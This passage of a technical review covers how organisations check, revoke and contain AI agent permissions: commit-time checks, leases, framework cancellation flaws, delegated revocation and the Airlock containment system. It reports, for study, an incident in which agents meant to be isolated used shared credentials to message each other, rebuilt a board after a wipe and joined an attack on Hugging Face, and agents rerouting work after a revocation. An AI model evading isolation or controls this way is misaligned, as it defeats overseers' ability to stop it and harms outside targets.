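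The retailer can recheck the total at the commit point and refuse the refund, or set aside 350 euros while the manager decides. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, compared the two approaches in a simulation where a competing request always arrived during the wait. Rechecking kept spending within the budget but made every pending approval useless. Setting money aside preserved every approval, though it slowed other work when many teams were active. It also blocks 350 euros of other refunds until the manager decides, even if that takes all day.

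Some harm happens before the commit point. If the agent sends a customer's name and bank details to an outside verification service while it prepares the refund, refusing the payment later does not retrieve that data. The retailer would need a separate check before that disclosure. The method also cannot be used to determine whether the manager was right to approve the refund.

### Which actions justify it

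Checking an action again just before it takes effect is most useful when the action waits a long time after its earlier check and the organisation cannot easily undo it. Suppose 1% of waiting approvals become invalid each day, at a steady rate. About one action in five million would lose its approval during the average gap of 1.7 seconds that Lilienthal and Hong measured in one test environment, compared with one in 200 during a 12-hour wait in a payment queue. An agent that sent 20 approved refunds a day through that queue would make one payment without valid approval every ten days on average, and forty such agents would make four a day.

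This estimate assumes that the timing is random. Someone who can delay a request, or change a file just after a person approves it, can exploit even a short gap. The estimate also leaves out cases where the approval never covered the action. Twelve of the 17 advisories describe that failure. It requires no delay, so comparing the exact action with the approval can be worthwhile even when the action runs immediately.

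Banks already check that many payments match what was approved. Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a set of European payment rules, requires the code that confirms such a payment to be specific to its amount and recipient, and a change to either invalidates the code. The rule doesn't require a check on the reason for the payment, so a refund for an empty parcel would pass as long as the amount and recipient stayed the same.

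Requiring exact approval for everything an agent does would mean it completes fewer tasks. In Tong and colleagues' tests, the strictest setting reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by 35 to 44 percentage points. The retailer could reserve full commit-time checks for refunds above 200 euros and emails to outside addresses, since both need a person's approval and are hard to take back.

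The emails would take more work than the refunds. An ordinary mail server has no access to the retailer's approvals, so the retailer would have to run its own outgoing mail gateway. The gateway would hold each message, compare its text and recipient with what the person approved, and check that the approval was still valid as it released the message.

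## How can a capability be taken back from a running agent?

The simplest way to take a capability back from a running agent is to remove the tool from its list, but this only stops the agent from making new calls. Calls already under way can still finish, jobs the agent has scheduled can still run, and credentials it has passed on can still be used. Revoking the agent's token or cancelling its run stops some of these but not all.

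Suppose the retailer notices a series of suspicious claims at noon on 10 June. It decides that the refund agent should pay no refunds until somebody has looked into the claims.

### Removing the tool

Before each step, the agent's software gives the model a list of the tools it may call. If the retailer deletes the refund tool at noon, the next list omits it. But the conversation still contains the tool's name and the details of earlier refunds, so the model may propose another call. The software has to refuse that call as well as hide the tool. Deleting the tool also leaves the payment credential valid, so any other program that holds it can still issue refunds.

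*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents that ties each temporary permission to the subtask that justified it. When the subtask ends, PORTICO automatically withdraws the permission, hides it, and refuses attempts to use it.

In the main example, an agent adds a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file, that file's test and the command that runs the test. A contract for the task names a second file that the agent may request if it needs to. The permission for that file then goes through four steps:

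1. The agent requests the second file. PORTICO finds it in the contract and issues handles, which are references that each work for one file and one kind of operation while the permission lasts.
2. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
3. The tests pass. PORTICO ends the permission and removes the handles from the agent's options.
4. If the agent tries an old handle, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

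PORTICO acts only on trusted events, such as the result of a test it launched itself or a decision by an authenticated person, so the agent cannot keep the permission by writing that it is still working. The retailer could similarly give its agent permission to refund one order and end that permission when the payment service confirms the refund.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that began with the same permissions and granted the same extra ones at the same moments, but never withdrew them. Agents completed the task in all ten runs with each system. In every run, the agent tried to read the temporary file again after the subtask ended. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the other system permitted all ten. In six scripted cases where the late attempt was a write, PORTICO refused all six and the other system carried them out. Each run included a late attempt by design, so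 these results show that the mechanism works but not how often agents reuse old permissions.

Refusing calls to expired options seems to matter more than hiding those options. Another version showed the agent a broad range of options throughout, including expired ones, but applied PORTICO's checks before carrying out any action. It also let no forbidden action through in 20 runs. It blocked 84 proposals, compared with PORTICO's 67, but in a smaller test PORTICO blocked more (48 against 39).

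Automatically withdrawing permissions can keep agents from finishing their tasks. In tests on real software projects, agents finished 31 of 42 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 with a system that never withdrew permissions. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to permissions that ended too early, contracts that offered no way to renew them, and agents that didn't ask for new ones.

PORTICO also can't cancel a call it has already permitted. This problem didn't arise in the tests because they handled one request at a time. A system that runs calls in parallel would have to check the handle again immediately before each call takes effect, much like a commit-time check.

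### Revoking the token

Removing a tool changes only what the agent's software offers. Revoking a token makes the payment service reject it, so the token should be useless to any program that holds it, including one that bypasses the agent's software.

How soon this takes effect depends on how the service checks the token. If the payment service checks with the token's issuer on every request, it rejects the first refund after noon. If it caches the issuer's responses, as a gateway may cache policy decisions, it rejects refunds only once those responses expire. Some services check only the token's signature and expiry date, so they accept a revoked token until it expires.

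*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that revocation applies to one named token. The agent may already have used that token to obtain another one or to start a job that never presents it again. A payment service may also have accepted a refund that it can book without checking the token again.

### Letting a lease expire

A lease is a permission that lapses after a set time unless the agent renews it. The issuer takes the capability back by refusing the next renewal. No message has to reach the agent or the payment service, so a lease also limits an agent that has lost contact with the retailer.

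With *N* agents and a lease of *L* seconds, the issuer handles *N*/*L* renewals a second. If the retailer is equally likely to revoke at any moment in the lease, the agent keeps its permission for an average of *L*/2 seconds after the revocation, and for *L* seconds at most. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 agents renew exactly when their leases expire and that the renewals are spread evenly over time.

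| Lease | Renewals per second | Average time a revoked agent stays active | Agents stopped by a 10-minute outage of the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | About 33 | 2.5 minutes | All 10,000 |
| 1 hour | About 3 | 30 minutes | About 1,700 |

The renewal rate multiplied by the average delay is always *N*/2, so halving the delay doubles the renewal rate. Even 33 renewals a second is a light load, far below the rate Fernandez's engine reached with its history in a separate database.

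Outages are a stronger argument against short leases. If the issuer is down for longer than the lease, every agent stops, including those nobody wanted to revoke. Agents can reduce this risk by renewing early. If they renew halfway through a five-minute lease, an outage of up to 2.5 minutes stops none of them. But the issuer then handles 67 renewals a second, and a revoked agent stays active for 3.75 minutes on average.

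A retailer can also combine the two methods by revoking the token at noon and relying on the lease for any service that doesn't learn of the revocation. Neither method necessarily stops a refund that the payment service accepted at 11:59 and will book overnight.

### Cancelling the run

An operator may stop the agent instead of changing its permissions. Cancelling a run leaves the agent's permission to pay refunds in place, so its next run can pay them again. Cancelling may also fail to stop work already under way.

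Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested how six agent frameworks pause, cancel and time out a run: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Each of these tests was a small program with fixed steps and no AI model, so the results depend only on the frameworks. A log entry stood for an action such as a payment.

An operator would reasonably expect that nothing consequential happens while a run waits for approval, that a rejected action never happens, that no action happens twice, and that nothing more happens after the framework reports a stop. Khan acknowledges that the vendors do not formally promise this, but argues that the functions' names and documentation imply it. None of the six frameworks fully met this expectation, and they failed in four ways.

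While one action waits for approval, another can still run. Suppose the refund agent asks a manager to approve a refund and, in the same step, starts an email telling the customer that the money is coming. The framework holds the refund but sends the email. If the manager then rejects the refund, the customer has already received a promise of payment.

When LangGraph resumes after a pause, it reruns the paused step from the beginning, so an action can happen twice. For example, if the step issued a refund before asking for approval of something else, it issues the refund again.

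An agent's action can still take effect after an operator cancels the run. Frameworks often run a slow tool on a separate thread, which works alongside the rest of the program. Cancelling makes the framework stop waiting for the thread but doesn't stop the thread itself. A refund, for example, can go out a few seconds after the operator sees that the run has ended.

For much the same reason, an action can happen after a timeout. The framework reports the timeout, but the tool keeps running.

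| Failure | Frameworks that failed | Frameworks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Another action runs during an approval pause | LangGraph (both versions), LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI | None; CrewAI asks for review only after a tool has run |
| An action happens twice after a pause | LangGraph (both versions) | LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| An action happens after a cancellation | All six | None |
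| An action happens after a timeout | LangGraph (both versions), Microsoft | LlamaIndex, OpenAI |

CrewAI fails the timeout test differently, because it reports the timeout only after the tool has finished. The caller waits past the deadline, and the action still happens. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, which at least makes the developer aware of the problem. Whether cancellation fails also depends on how the developer wrote the tool. LangGraph's Python version and the Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks did stop tools that ran without a separate thread.

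Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find out when the approval failure occurs. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, and none of the 694 later actions did. A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid this failure by putting the approval request in a step before any action that should wait for it.

Khan also tested Temporal, a system that companies use to keep long processes running through crashes. It did not repeat finished actions, but other actions still ran during an approval pause, and some finished after a cancellation or timeout. Temporal's documentation describes how its cancellation and timeouts work, so an operator who has read it would have less reason to expect them to stop every action.

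### How often the approval failure occurs

Khan then connected live models to LangGraph to see whether they trigger the approval failure. Four models each attempted three tasks, 100 times per task. An action went ahead during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model.

These numbers apply only under the test's conditions. The three tasks were the ones most likely to cause the failure, out of ten that Khan had written. The tools returned prepared replies. Whenever a model requested the consequential action together with a harmless lookup, the test program put the approval request on one branch and the action on another. Every such request led to a failure, so the 215 runs measure how often the models combined calls on these tasks.

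The problem was much rarer on ordinary customer service tasks from tau-bench. Two models made 71 batches of calls that included an action needing approval, and none of these batches also contained a harmless lookup. But GPT-4o combined two or more changes to the database in 9 of its 52 batches. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks that need two separate actions, such as publishing a program and announcing it, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. Paying a refund and emailing the customer is a task of this kind.

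Khan found 13 direct user reports of related failures in public issue trackers, including one of a process that ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. None describes an action that ran while someone was deciding whether to approve. Such cases could easily go unnoticed, because a person who rejects an action has little reason to check whether something else has already happened.

### An external gate for stopped runs

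Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every tool has to ask before it acts. It applies four rules:

- It holds an action that needs approval until a person decides.
- It refuses a rejected action, however often the agent asks again.
- It refuses a second request for an action it has already released.
- It refuses every request from a cancelled run.

When Khan routed the same 1,200 live runs through SoundGate, no action went ahead during a pause. The frameworks still start actions at the wrong moment, but SoundGate holds them.

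SoundGate's check took a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write, and at most 3.3, in customer service conversations that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. It released all 20 legitimate writes in that test. Twenty conversations are too few to rule out a small effect on how many tasks agents complete, but the delay is negligible.

SoundGate can recognise a repeated action only if the tool gives it the same name each time, such as "refund for order 1234". If the tool generates a new identifier for every attempt, SoundGate treats a repeated refund as a new action. A tool that a developer forgot to connect to SoundGate would also bypass it, as with Fernandez's wrappers. Khan therefore tested SoundGate as the only network connection, much as OpenShell uses its proxy, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error instead.

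If the retailer cancels the agent's run at noon, SoundGate refuses a refund request that arrives at 12:01. But it can't take back a refund it released at 11:59, even if the payment service hasn't booked it yet.

### Cancelling work on another company's system

When a tool runs on another company's server, the agent's software can only ask that server to stop. In MCP, the common tool standard, a server that receives a cancellation notice should stop processing the request, but it may ignore the notice in some cases, such as when it does not recognise the request (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under the July 2026 revision, software that has waited too long for a reply should cancel the request by closing the connection that would have carried the reply or, for a program on the same machine, by sending a notice (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The agent's software cannot tell from either step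 whether the tool had already acted.

Longer jobs, such as preparing a report, can use an extension called Tasks, which is part of the July 2026 specification, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. When a server accepts such a job, it returns an identifier that the agent's software uses to check the job's status. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes cancellation as cooperative, meaning that the server must acknowledge a cancellation request but does not have to stop the work. A job may therefore end as "completed" after the agent's software has asked to cancel it.

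The extension also lets the agent's software delete its record of the job as soon as it has sent the cancellation. Software that does this may never detect that the refund went out. The retailer should instead have its software keep checking the job until it reaches a final status.

A2A, a standard that lets agents hand tasks to one another, has a similar cancel operation. Google Cloud's reference page for the operation, *Method*, says the caller should expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation. A lack of updates doesn't prove that the agent has stopped working. The data company Redpanda likewise describes cancellation as cooperative in *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, and notes that the agent may already have finished.

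### What delegation leaves behind

An agent delegates when it passes part of its authority to another agent or service. Suppose that by noon on 10 June the refund agent has a refund waiting in the payment service's queue and has set up a nightly job that retries failed payments. The job has a separate credential, which the agent obtained with its own token.

| What the retailer does at noon | The agent's next refund | The refund in the queue | The nightly job |
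|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the refund tool and refuses calls to it | Stops | Goes out | Keeps paying |
| Revokes the agent's token | Stops once the payment service learns of it | Goes out | Keeps paying |
| Refuses to renew the agent's lease | Stops when the lease expires | Goes out | Keeps paying unless its credential expires too |
| Cancels the run | Stops in this run, but a new run can pay | Goes out | Keeps paying |
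| Closes every path that the permission opened | Stops | Stops, unless the payment service books it first | Stops |

The table assumes that the payment service doesn't check the agent's permission again when it books the refund. To close every path, the retailer needs to know which permissions came from the one it is withdrawing and whether any of them have another valid basis.

*ResidualAuth* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that schedules a data export. Before the export runs, the organisation withdraws the permission of the manager who authorised the agent. The export must not run if the agent's authority came only from that manager, but it may run if somebody else independently authorised the agent. A record of who can currently do what would look the same in both cases. The organisation therefore has to record who granted each permission, or at least enough of that history to work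 out which permissions survive a later revocation.

### Shared agents with a second valid grant

The same question arises when several teams share an agent. Suppose the retailer's returns and billing teams have each authorised a shared agent that checks bank details, and that agent has authorised another that sends notifications. The returns team then withdraws its permission.

A system that revokes the shared agent and everything below it would stop both agents, even though the billing team still relies on them. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) calls this over-revocation. The opposite error, under-revocation, occurs when a system revokes only its own organisation's agents. If the notification agent belongs to another company and its only authority came through the withdrawn permission, such a system would leave it active.

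Liu and colleagues treat agents as points in a graph *G* and each delegation as an arrow *e* from one agent to another. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of arrows reaches it from a trusted starting point. Let reach(*G*) be the set of all such agents. Withdrawing the arrow *e* should then revoke exactly

reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

where the backslash means "except for". In words, it should revoke the agents that had authority before and have no path left afterwards. In the example this set is empty, because both agents keep a path through the billing team.

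If both teams withdraw at the same time, the system has to check the two withdrawals together. If it tests each one separately against the original graph, it finds a surviving path both times and revokes nothing, even though no path is left.

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. Revoking everything below the withdrawn grant would have stopped 320 shared agents that still had another valid grant. The researchers' method kept all 320 running, though repeated runs mean these cases represent far fewer distinct situations. Of the 25 combinations, 13 involved an agent with more than one grant, but these were test workflows, so the proportion in real companies could be quite different.

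The formula applies only where a single valid path is enough. If the retailer's policy requires both teams to authorise the agent, the agent should stop if either team withdraws its authorisation. Liu and colleagues also leave open how a revocation reaches every service and what happens to work the agents have already started.

### Closing every path

Zhu and Wang use a procedure they call root-scoped quiescence to deal with work that has already started. The root is the original permission from which others derive, here the retailer's permission for the agent to pay refunds. The procedure aims to establish that this permission can no longer cause any new effect. The agent may continue with other work.

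The first step is the cut. At noon, the retailer's permission system permanently records that the old permission has ended and stops issuing anything based on it. In the same step, it finalizes the list of services to check and the list of messages that agents and services have sent each other under the old permission. The cut doesn't stop programs that already hold a valid credential.

Stopping those programs requires a barrier at each service. Once the payment service installs its barrier, it refuses every action that relies on the old permission. The service has to apply the barrier at the commit point, as in commit-time authorization. If it installs the barrier at 12:04, it refuses a refund that reaches the commit point at 12:06. A refund that passed the commit point at 12:02 goes ahead, but the service has to issue a receipt for it. Each service needs to order only its own events, so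 different companies' clocks don't have to agree.

A message can still be between two services when both of them report that they have nothing left to do. The refund agent may have sent a payment request just before noon that has left its outgoing queue and has not yet reached the payment service. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message a unique identifier and require, in simplified notation, that

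S = T = A

Here T is the list of messages fixed at the cut, S is the set of messages the services report having sent, and A is the set of messages with exactly one recorded ending. A message ends when the receiving service accepts it, a barrier refuses it, or it expires under an enforced deadline. Comparing identifiers is safer than comparing totals, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out in a count.

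When a permission is withdrawn, work it shared with another permission may continue under that other one, as in VERA, but only after an explicit switch. The system checks that the other permission is current and sufficient on its own, and that the remaining work is unchanged. Otherwise, an agent could keep using the withdrawn permission while claiming to use the other. If the work needs both permissions, it can't continue.

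The procedure ends with one of three verdicts:

- Quiescent: every service has installed its barrier, and the evidence accounts for every action and message under the old permission.
- Not quiescent: the evidence shows something still active, such as the nightly job.
- Indeterminate: the evidence shows nothing active, but some of it is missing or contradictory.

Waiting longer never changes either of the last two verdicts to the first. If the payment service doesn't respond, the retailer gets "indeterminate" no matter how many times it tries. An operator who saw only a "cancelled" message from the agent's software might have assumed that everything had stopped.

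Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases. In the main comparison, a separate program had scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. When the action was only cancelled, it still went through in both cases, even though the program had acknowledged the cancellation. The cut without a barrier also let it through, in one case. With the cut and the barrier together, the service refused the action in both cases. The barrier also held after a restart, and against a program that had loaded its data before the cut.

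The test used simulated actions on one machine, with no real payment service, MCP server or A2A agent. It shows that the steps work together as designed, but getting other companies to support them may be harder. The procedure relies on a complete list of services, and each service has to report what it has accepted and install a barrier. If the retailer left a payment route off the list, that route could still be open when the verdict is "quiescent".

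A "quiescent" verdict also doesn't mean the retailer has reversed earlier payments or decided what to do about unfinished work. The refund that the payment service accepted at 12:02 still reaches the customer.

Some outside services will offer no barrier, but the retailer can still limit what they do by giving them only credentials with an enforced expiry time. If a credential expires at 13:00, the service can't use it to start anything new after that. But if the service can't report what it accepted before 13:00, the verdict remains "indeterminate".

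## What does revoking a capability from a live agent break?

Revoking a capability can leave a task half finished, and the organisation may not be able to tell whether the agent's last action took effect. Revocation can also stop work unrelated to the problem that prompted it. Planning reduces this damage, but some protective measures also keep the capability in use for longer.

### Work left half done

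Suppose the refund agent is partway through a refund of 150 euros when the retailer revokes its access to the payment service at noon on 10 June. The refund takes four steps:

1. The agent changes the order's status to "refund in progress".
2. It calls the payment service, which debits the retailer's account and sends the money.
3. It fetches the payment's confirmation number and changes the status to "refunded".
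4. It emails the customer.

Suppose a retailer revokes an agent's access to the payment service just after the agent issues a refund. The debit has gone through, but the agent can no longer fetch the confirmation number, so the order stays marked "refund in progress" and the customer gets no email. If she calls the next day, an employee who sees the open order may refund her again.

Somebody has to finish the task or undo it. Finishing is easier here, because an employee with payment access can look up the transfer, close the order and write to the customer. Undoing it requires compensating steps, each of which counteracts an earlier step. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this method for databases in 1987 and called such a task a saga. If the task has steps T₁ to Tₙ, and Cᵢ is the compensating step for Tᵢ, the system should carry out either the whole task,

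T₁, T₂, ..., Tₙ

or, if it has to give up after step *j*,

T₁, ..., Tⱼ, Cⱼ, ..., C₁

The compensating steps run in reverse order, so the retailer would recover the money before it reopened the order.

| Step | Compensating step | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Change the order's status | Change it back | An entry in the order's history |
| Send the money | Cancel the transfer, or ask the customer to return it | Once the money has arrived, a debt that the customer may not repay |
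| Email the customer | None | The customer has read the message, and a correction only adds another |

Zhou and Zhang make the same distinction between money and information. A compensating payment may help an organisation recover from an unwanted purchase, but nothing can reverse an unauthorized disclosure. An irreversible step is therefore best placed at the end of the task, where an interruption is most likely to come before it.

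Revocation can also stop an agent from undoing its earlier actions. After noon, the refund agent can't cancel its own transfer, because cancelling also requires access to the payment service. The retailer could give a separate recovery program permission to look up and cancel payments but not to make them.

### Unknown outcomes and shared limits

Suppose the agent requests the payment at 11:59 and has received no reply when the retailer revokes the agent's access. The payment service may have sent the money, may still be working on the request, or may never have received it. As Zhou and Zhang point out, revocation blocks a retry but does not show whether the original request went through.

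The retailer therefore has to treat the 150 euros as possibly spent. Suppose its refund budget is 1,000 euros a day, it has already paid out 700, and employees take over the refunds at noon. They may spend

limit − confirmed payments − reserved amounts = 1,000 − 700 − 150 = 150 euros

If the retailer releases the reserved amount too early, the employees can pay out 300 euros, bringing the day's total to 1,150 euros if the agent's request did go through.

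Zhou and Zhang describe a similar problem with delegation. A user authorises an agent to buy one item, and the agent passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they can buy two items. To prevent this, the system needs one shared allowance that it checks and reserves in a single indivisible step, so that once one agent has reserved the item, the other can't.

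A timeout makes this harder. If agent A's purchase gets no reply and the user then revokes the permission, releasing its reservation could let agent B buy a second item. Keeping the reservation indefinitely could mean that nobody buys the item at all. How soon the system can settle the matter depends on what the seller's service offers:

- A service that can cancel submitted requests may still prevent the purchase.
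- A service that reports the status of a request can show whether the purchase happened.
- A service that recognises repeated requests makes a retry safe, but it may not report whether the first attempt succeeded.

Recognising repeated requests does little for an agent that has lost its permission, because the agent is no longer allowed to retry. Someone else with valid authority has to send the retry or ask about the original request.

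Repeated requests are also harder to recognise from an agent. Conventional software retries a failed request with the same identifier. An agent may instead make a new plan, such as splitting a 150-euro refund into two of 75 or switching to another tool, and the new requests will look unrelated to the old one. The retailer can reduce this risk by recording the reservation against the customer's order, so any further payment for that order has to wait.

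### Stopping too much or too little

Faulty data can spread from one agent to others before anybody notices, so revoking only the first agent's permissions may come too late. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough et al., 2026) cites an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation during internal cybersecurity tests used their shared credentials for a software repository to exchange messages. Halting the experiments and wiping the repository did not end the messaging. Within two days, newly started agents had built another message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

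Zhan and colleagues' Airlock system tries to stop only the work that a fault has reached. Software on each machine records what every agent reads and writes, and carries out external actions on the agents' behalf. When a monitor flags a faulty output, Airlock traces it through these records to every agent that has used it. It then contains the fault in one of two ways.

Full quarantine pauses every affected agent and blocks its output. The alternative, an "optimized cut", looks for the least disruptive set of restrictions that separates the affected work from the actions the operator wants to protect. Let *c*(*a*) be the estimated cost to healthy work of a restriction *a*, such as revoking one permission. Airlock chooses the set *C* that minimises

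the sum of c(a) over all a in C

on condition that no path remains from the affected work to a protected action. A restriction counts only if it can arrive in time:

current time + 50 ms + L < d

Here *L* is the delay Airlock allows for reaching the machine, 400 milliseconds by default, and *d* is the earliest time the harmful action could happen. Because agents keep working during the calculation, Airlock can impose temporary holds that are broader than necessary. It releases them once every machine has confirmed its restrictions and the records show no path is open. The median time to reach that point was 0.18 seconds.

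Zhan and colleagues compared these methods with simpler ones in 54 runs. The agents in these runs followed fixed plans without a language model.

| What the operator stops | Runs with no harmful action after the alert | Healthy work finished without a rerun (median) |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty agent's output | 3 of 54 | 100% |
| The faulty agent's team | 15 of 54 | 99% |
| Every protected action, by any agent | 54 of 54 | 65% |
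| Every task that the plan places after the fault | 54 of 54 | 38% |
| Affected agents (Airlock's full quarantine) | 54 of 54 | 83% |
| Selected permissions and tasks (Airlock's optimized cut) | 54 of 54 | 100% |

The built-in controls of common agent software had the same weaknesses. With A2A, the standard for handing tasks between agents, cancelling the faulty agent prevented further harm in only 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling every agent prevented it in all 42 but preserved none of the healthy work. LangGraph can return a workflow to a state saved before the fault and run it again. Doing so prevented harm in all 18 runs, but only 16 percent of the healthy work survived without a rerun. The reruns also repeated 25 external actions.

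In most of these workflows, the optimized cut had no clear advantage over full quarantine, which also needed fewer than half as many control messages. The cut was much better when affected agents kept starting new tasks. In ten such runs, it preserved all the healthy work, compared with 54 percent under full quarantine.

A narrow restriction protects only what the operator has listed. In one test, a home assistant had already stored a corrupted schedule in its memory when the alert came. The optimized cut revoked its permission to control a lamp but let it keep answering questions, because the operator had not listed answers as protected. The assistant gave an average of 32.6 wrong answers per run and no correct ones, while full quarantine stopped it from answering.

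The cut worked better when the fault affected only part of what the assistant had to answer. Zhan and colleagues also had language-model agents prepare real meeting rooms from a calendar that contained one false booking. Neither full quarantine nor the cut let a wrong lamp command or announcement through after the alert. The assistant answered none of its six questions about the schedule under full quarantine. Under the cut, it answered five correctly and got the one about the corrupted room wrong.

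Airlock depends on complete records and on an alert that identifies the right source. It is not designed for agents that adapt to evade it. It can also fall behind, because one central program collects all the records. In a stress test with up to 63 sites, records arrived as much as 91 seconds late, and harmful actions followed the alert in 21 of 22 runs. Airlock did not report the fault as contained in any of them.

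### What agents do after a refusal

An agent that loses one permission usually has others, and it may use them to continue. In Santos-Grueiro's coding tasks, the protected service rejected requests to publish code after a silent revocation. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then published the code to staging, a separate test environment, in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other.

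The models were allowed to do this because the instructions named staging as the fallback, and staging had its own approval. The experiment shows that capable models can follow a planned alternative, but not what they do when nobody has provided one. If the refund agent loses its payment tool but can still issue store vouchers, it might compensate the customer with a voucher of the same value. To prevent this, the retailer would have to revoke both permissions or tell the agent to pass such cases to a person.

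Agents can also give up on work they could still finish. In 42 runs per model on Santos-Grueiro's other tasks, the agent still had a permitted way to finish the task after the change, such as rereading a record and requesting the action again with current facts. GPT found it in 30 runs, Fable in 29, Gemma 4 31B in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen2.5-7B in nine. Fable's provider refused to let it continue in 13 of its runs, so its figure understates what it could do. In another 66 runs per model, the owner had withdrawn the authority without replacing it, so the agent could only stop.

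To choose correctly, the agent needs an accurate account of what happened. That account comes from the harness, the program around a model that runs its tools and reports the results. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists ways harnesses misreport what happened, drawn mostly from building one called Crewroom. Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in three trials. Each time, Crewroom immediately recorded that the command had been "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished. If the command had been a refund, the agent could have wrongly told the customer that no money was coming.

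The opposite mistake is to report a stop as a refusal. When an operator stops an agent that is waiting for approval, the harness has to close the approval request, and Joshi warns that the model may then receive the message "denied, do not retry". A refund agent that resumed later with this message in its history might tell the customer that a manager had rejected the claim.

Joshi recommends separate messages for an action that did not run, one that did not finish and one that nobody refused. After a crash, an action with no recorded result should carry the warning "outcome unknown, check before repeating". A refusal message should name who or what refused the action and state that it did not happen, because "denied" alone encourages retries and workarounds. Joshi leaves open how much the wording changes what models do, and most of the evidence comes from one developer's tests of their own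 harness.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

An outside authority can also revoke a model that many companies' agents depend on. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

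The order covered only foreign nationals, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by cutting off everyone. Companies that used the models through another provider also lost access. A notice from Amazon Web Services (AWS), copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), states that Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions.

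Published accounts of the effects on customers contain few details. The State of AI, a newsletter-style site, reports that running sessions ended in errors and that new requests went to a weaker model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that internal tools and customer workflows might call the models, and suggested finding those connections and disabling or rerouting them.

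The clearest account of what happened to agents comes from Cosmic, a company whose customers use agents to manage website content. In *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, Spiro (2026) writes that Cosmic automatically moved every agent that used Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, and that the agents ran without interruption. Cosmic is describing its own product, and Spiro gives no figures for how well the agents worked on Opus 4.8.

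Switching to a fallback model keeps agents running, but as with any change of model, earlier security tests may no longer apply. A company could test the fallback in advance, along with the main model.

About two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. But the agents that Cosmic had moved to Opus 4.8 stayed on it until their owners noticed and switched them back by hand.

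Whether the sudden cut-off was justified depends on how dangerous the models were. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The order did not detail the government's concern, so outsiders can't easily compare the harm it prevented with the disruption it caused. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has great power to shut down such models but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it.

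### How to lower the cost of revocation

Some ways of softening a revocation delay it, and the capability can keep doing harm in the meantime. If the harm averages *h* per hour, a delay of *t* hours is worthwhile only when

h × t < the disruption that the delay avoids

Suppose the suspicious claims of 10 June cost the retailer 40 euros an hour. Revoking the payment permission at noon would interrupt 12 refunds, and each would take 5 euros of staff time to sort out, or 60 euros in all. If the retailer blocks new refunds at noon but gives the agent three minutes to finish those 12, the delay costs at most 2 euros. A day's notice would cost 960 euros. The retailer should still hold any of the 12 that resemble the suspicious claims. If the agent might be sending customers' bank details to a stranger, even three minutes could be too long.

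**Dry runs.** The retailer can test a revocation as it would a new rule, by first logging what the change would block. The log could reveal that the agent needs payment access to fetch confirmation numbers, or that a nightly job uses the same credential. Microsoft's warnings about outages on the Power Platform were about dependencies like these. A dry run during an incident would let the harm continue, so the retailer should do one before any incident and repeat it when the workflow changes.

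Advance notice suits planned changes, such as retiring an old tool. It is dangerous when the retailer is responding to fraud or an attack, because it gives the people responsible time to act. The retailer can still notify the agent at the moment of revocation, as in Santos-Grueiro's tests. This doesn't delay the revocation, and it lets the agent tell customers that a person will take over.

If paying, cancelling and looking up payments are separate permissions, the retailer can revoke the first and still let the agent finish its records. The retailer has to separate them before it needs to revoke one. Anthropic's systems could not isolate the narrower target of the Commerce Department's order, so everyone lost access. But very narrow permissions also cause interruptions, as PORTICO's unfinished tasks showed.

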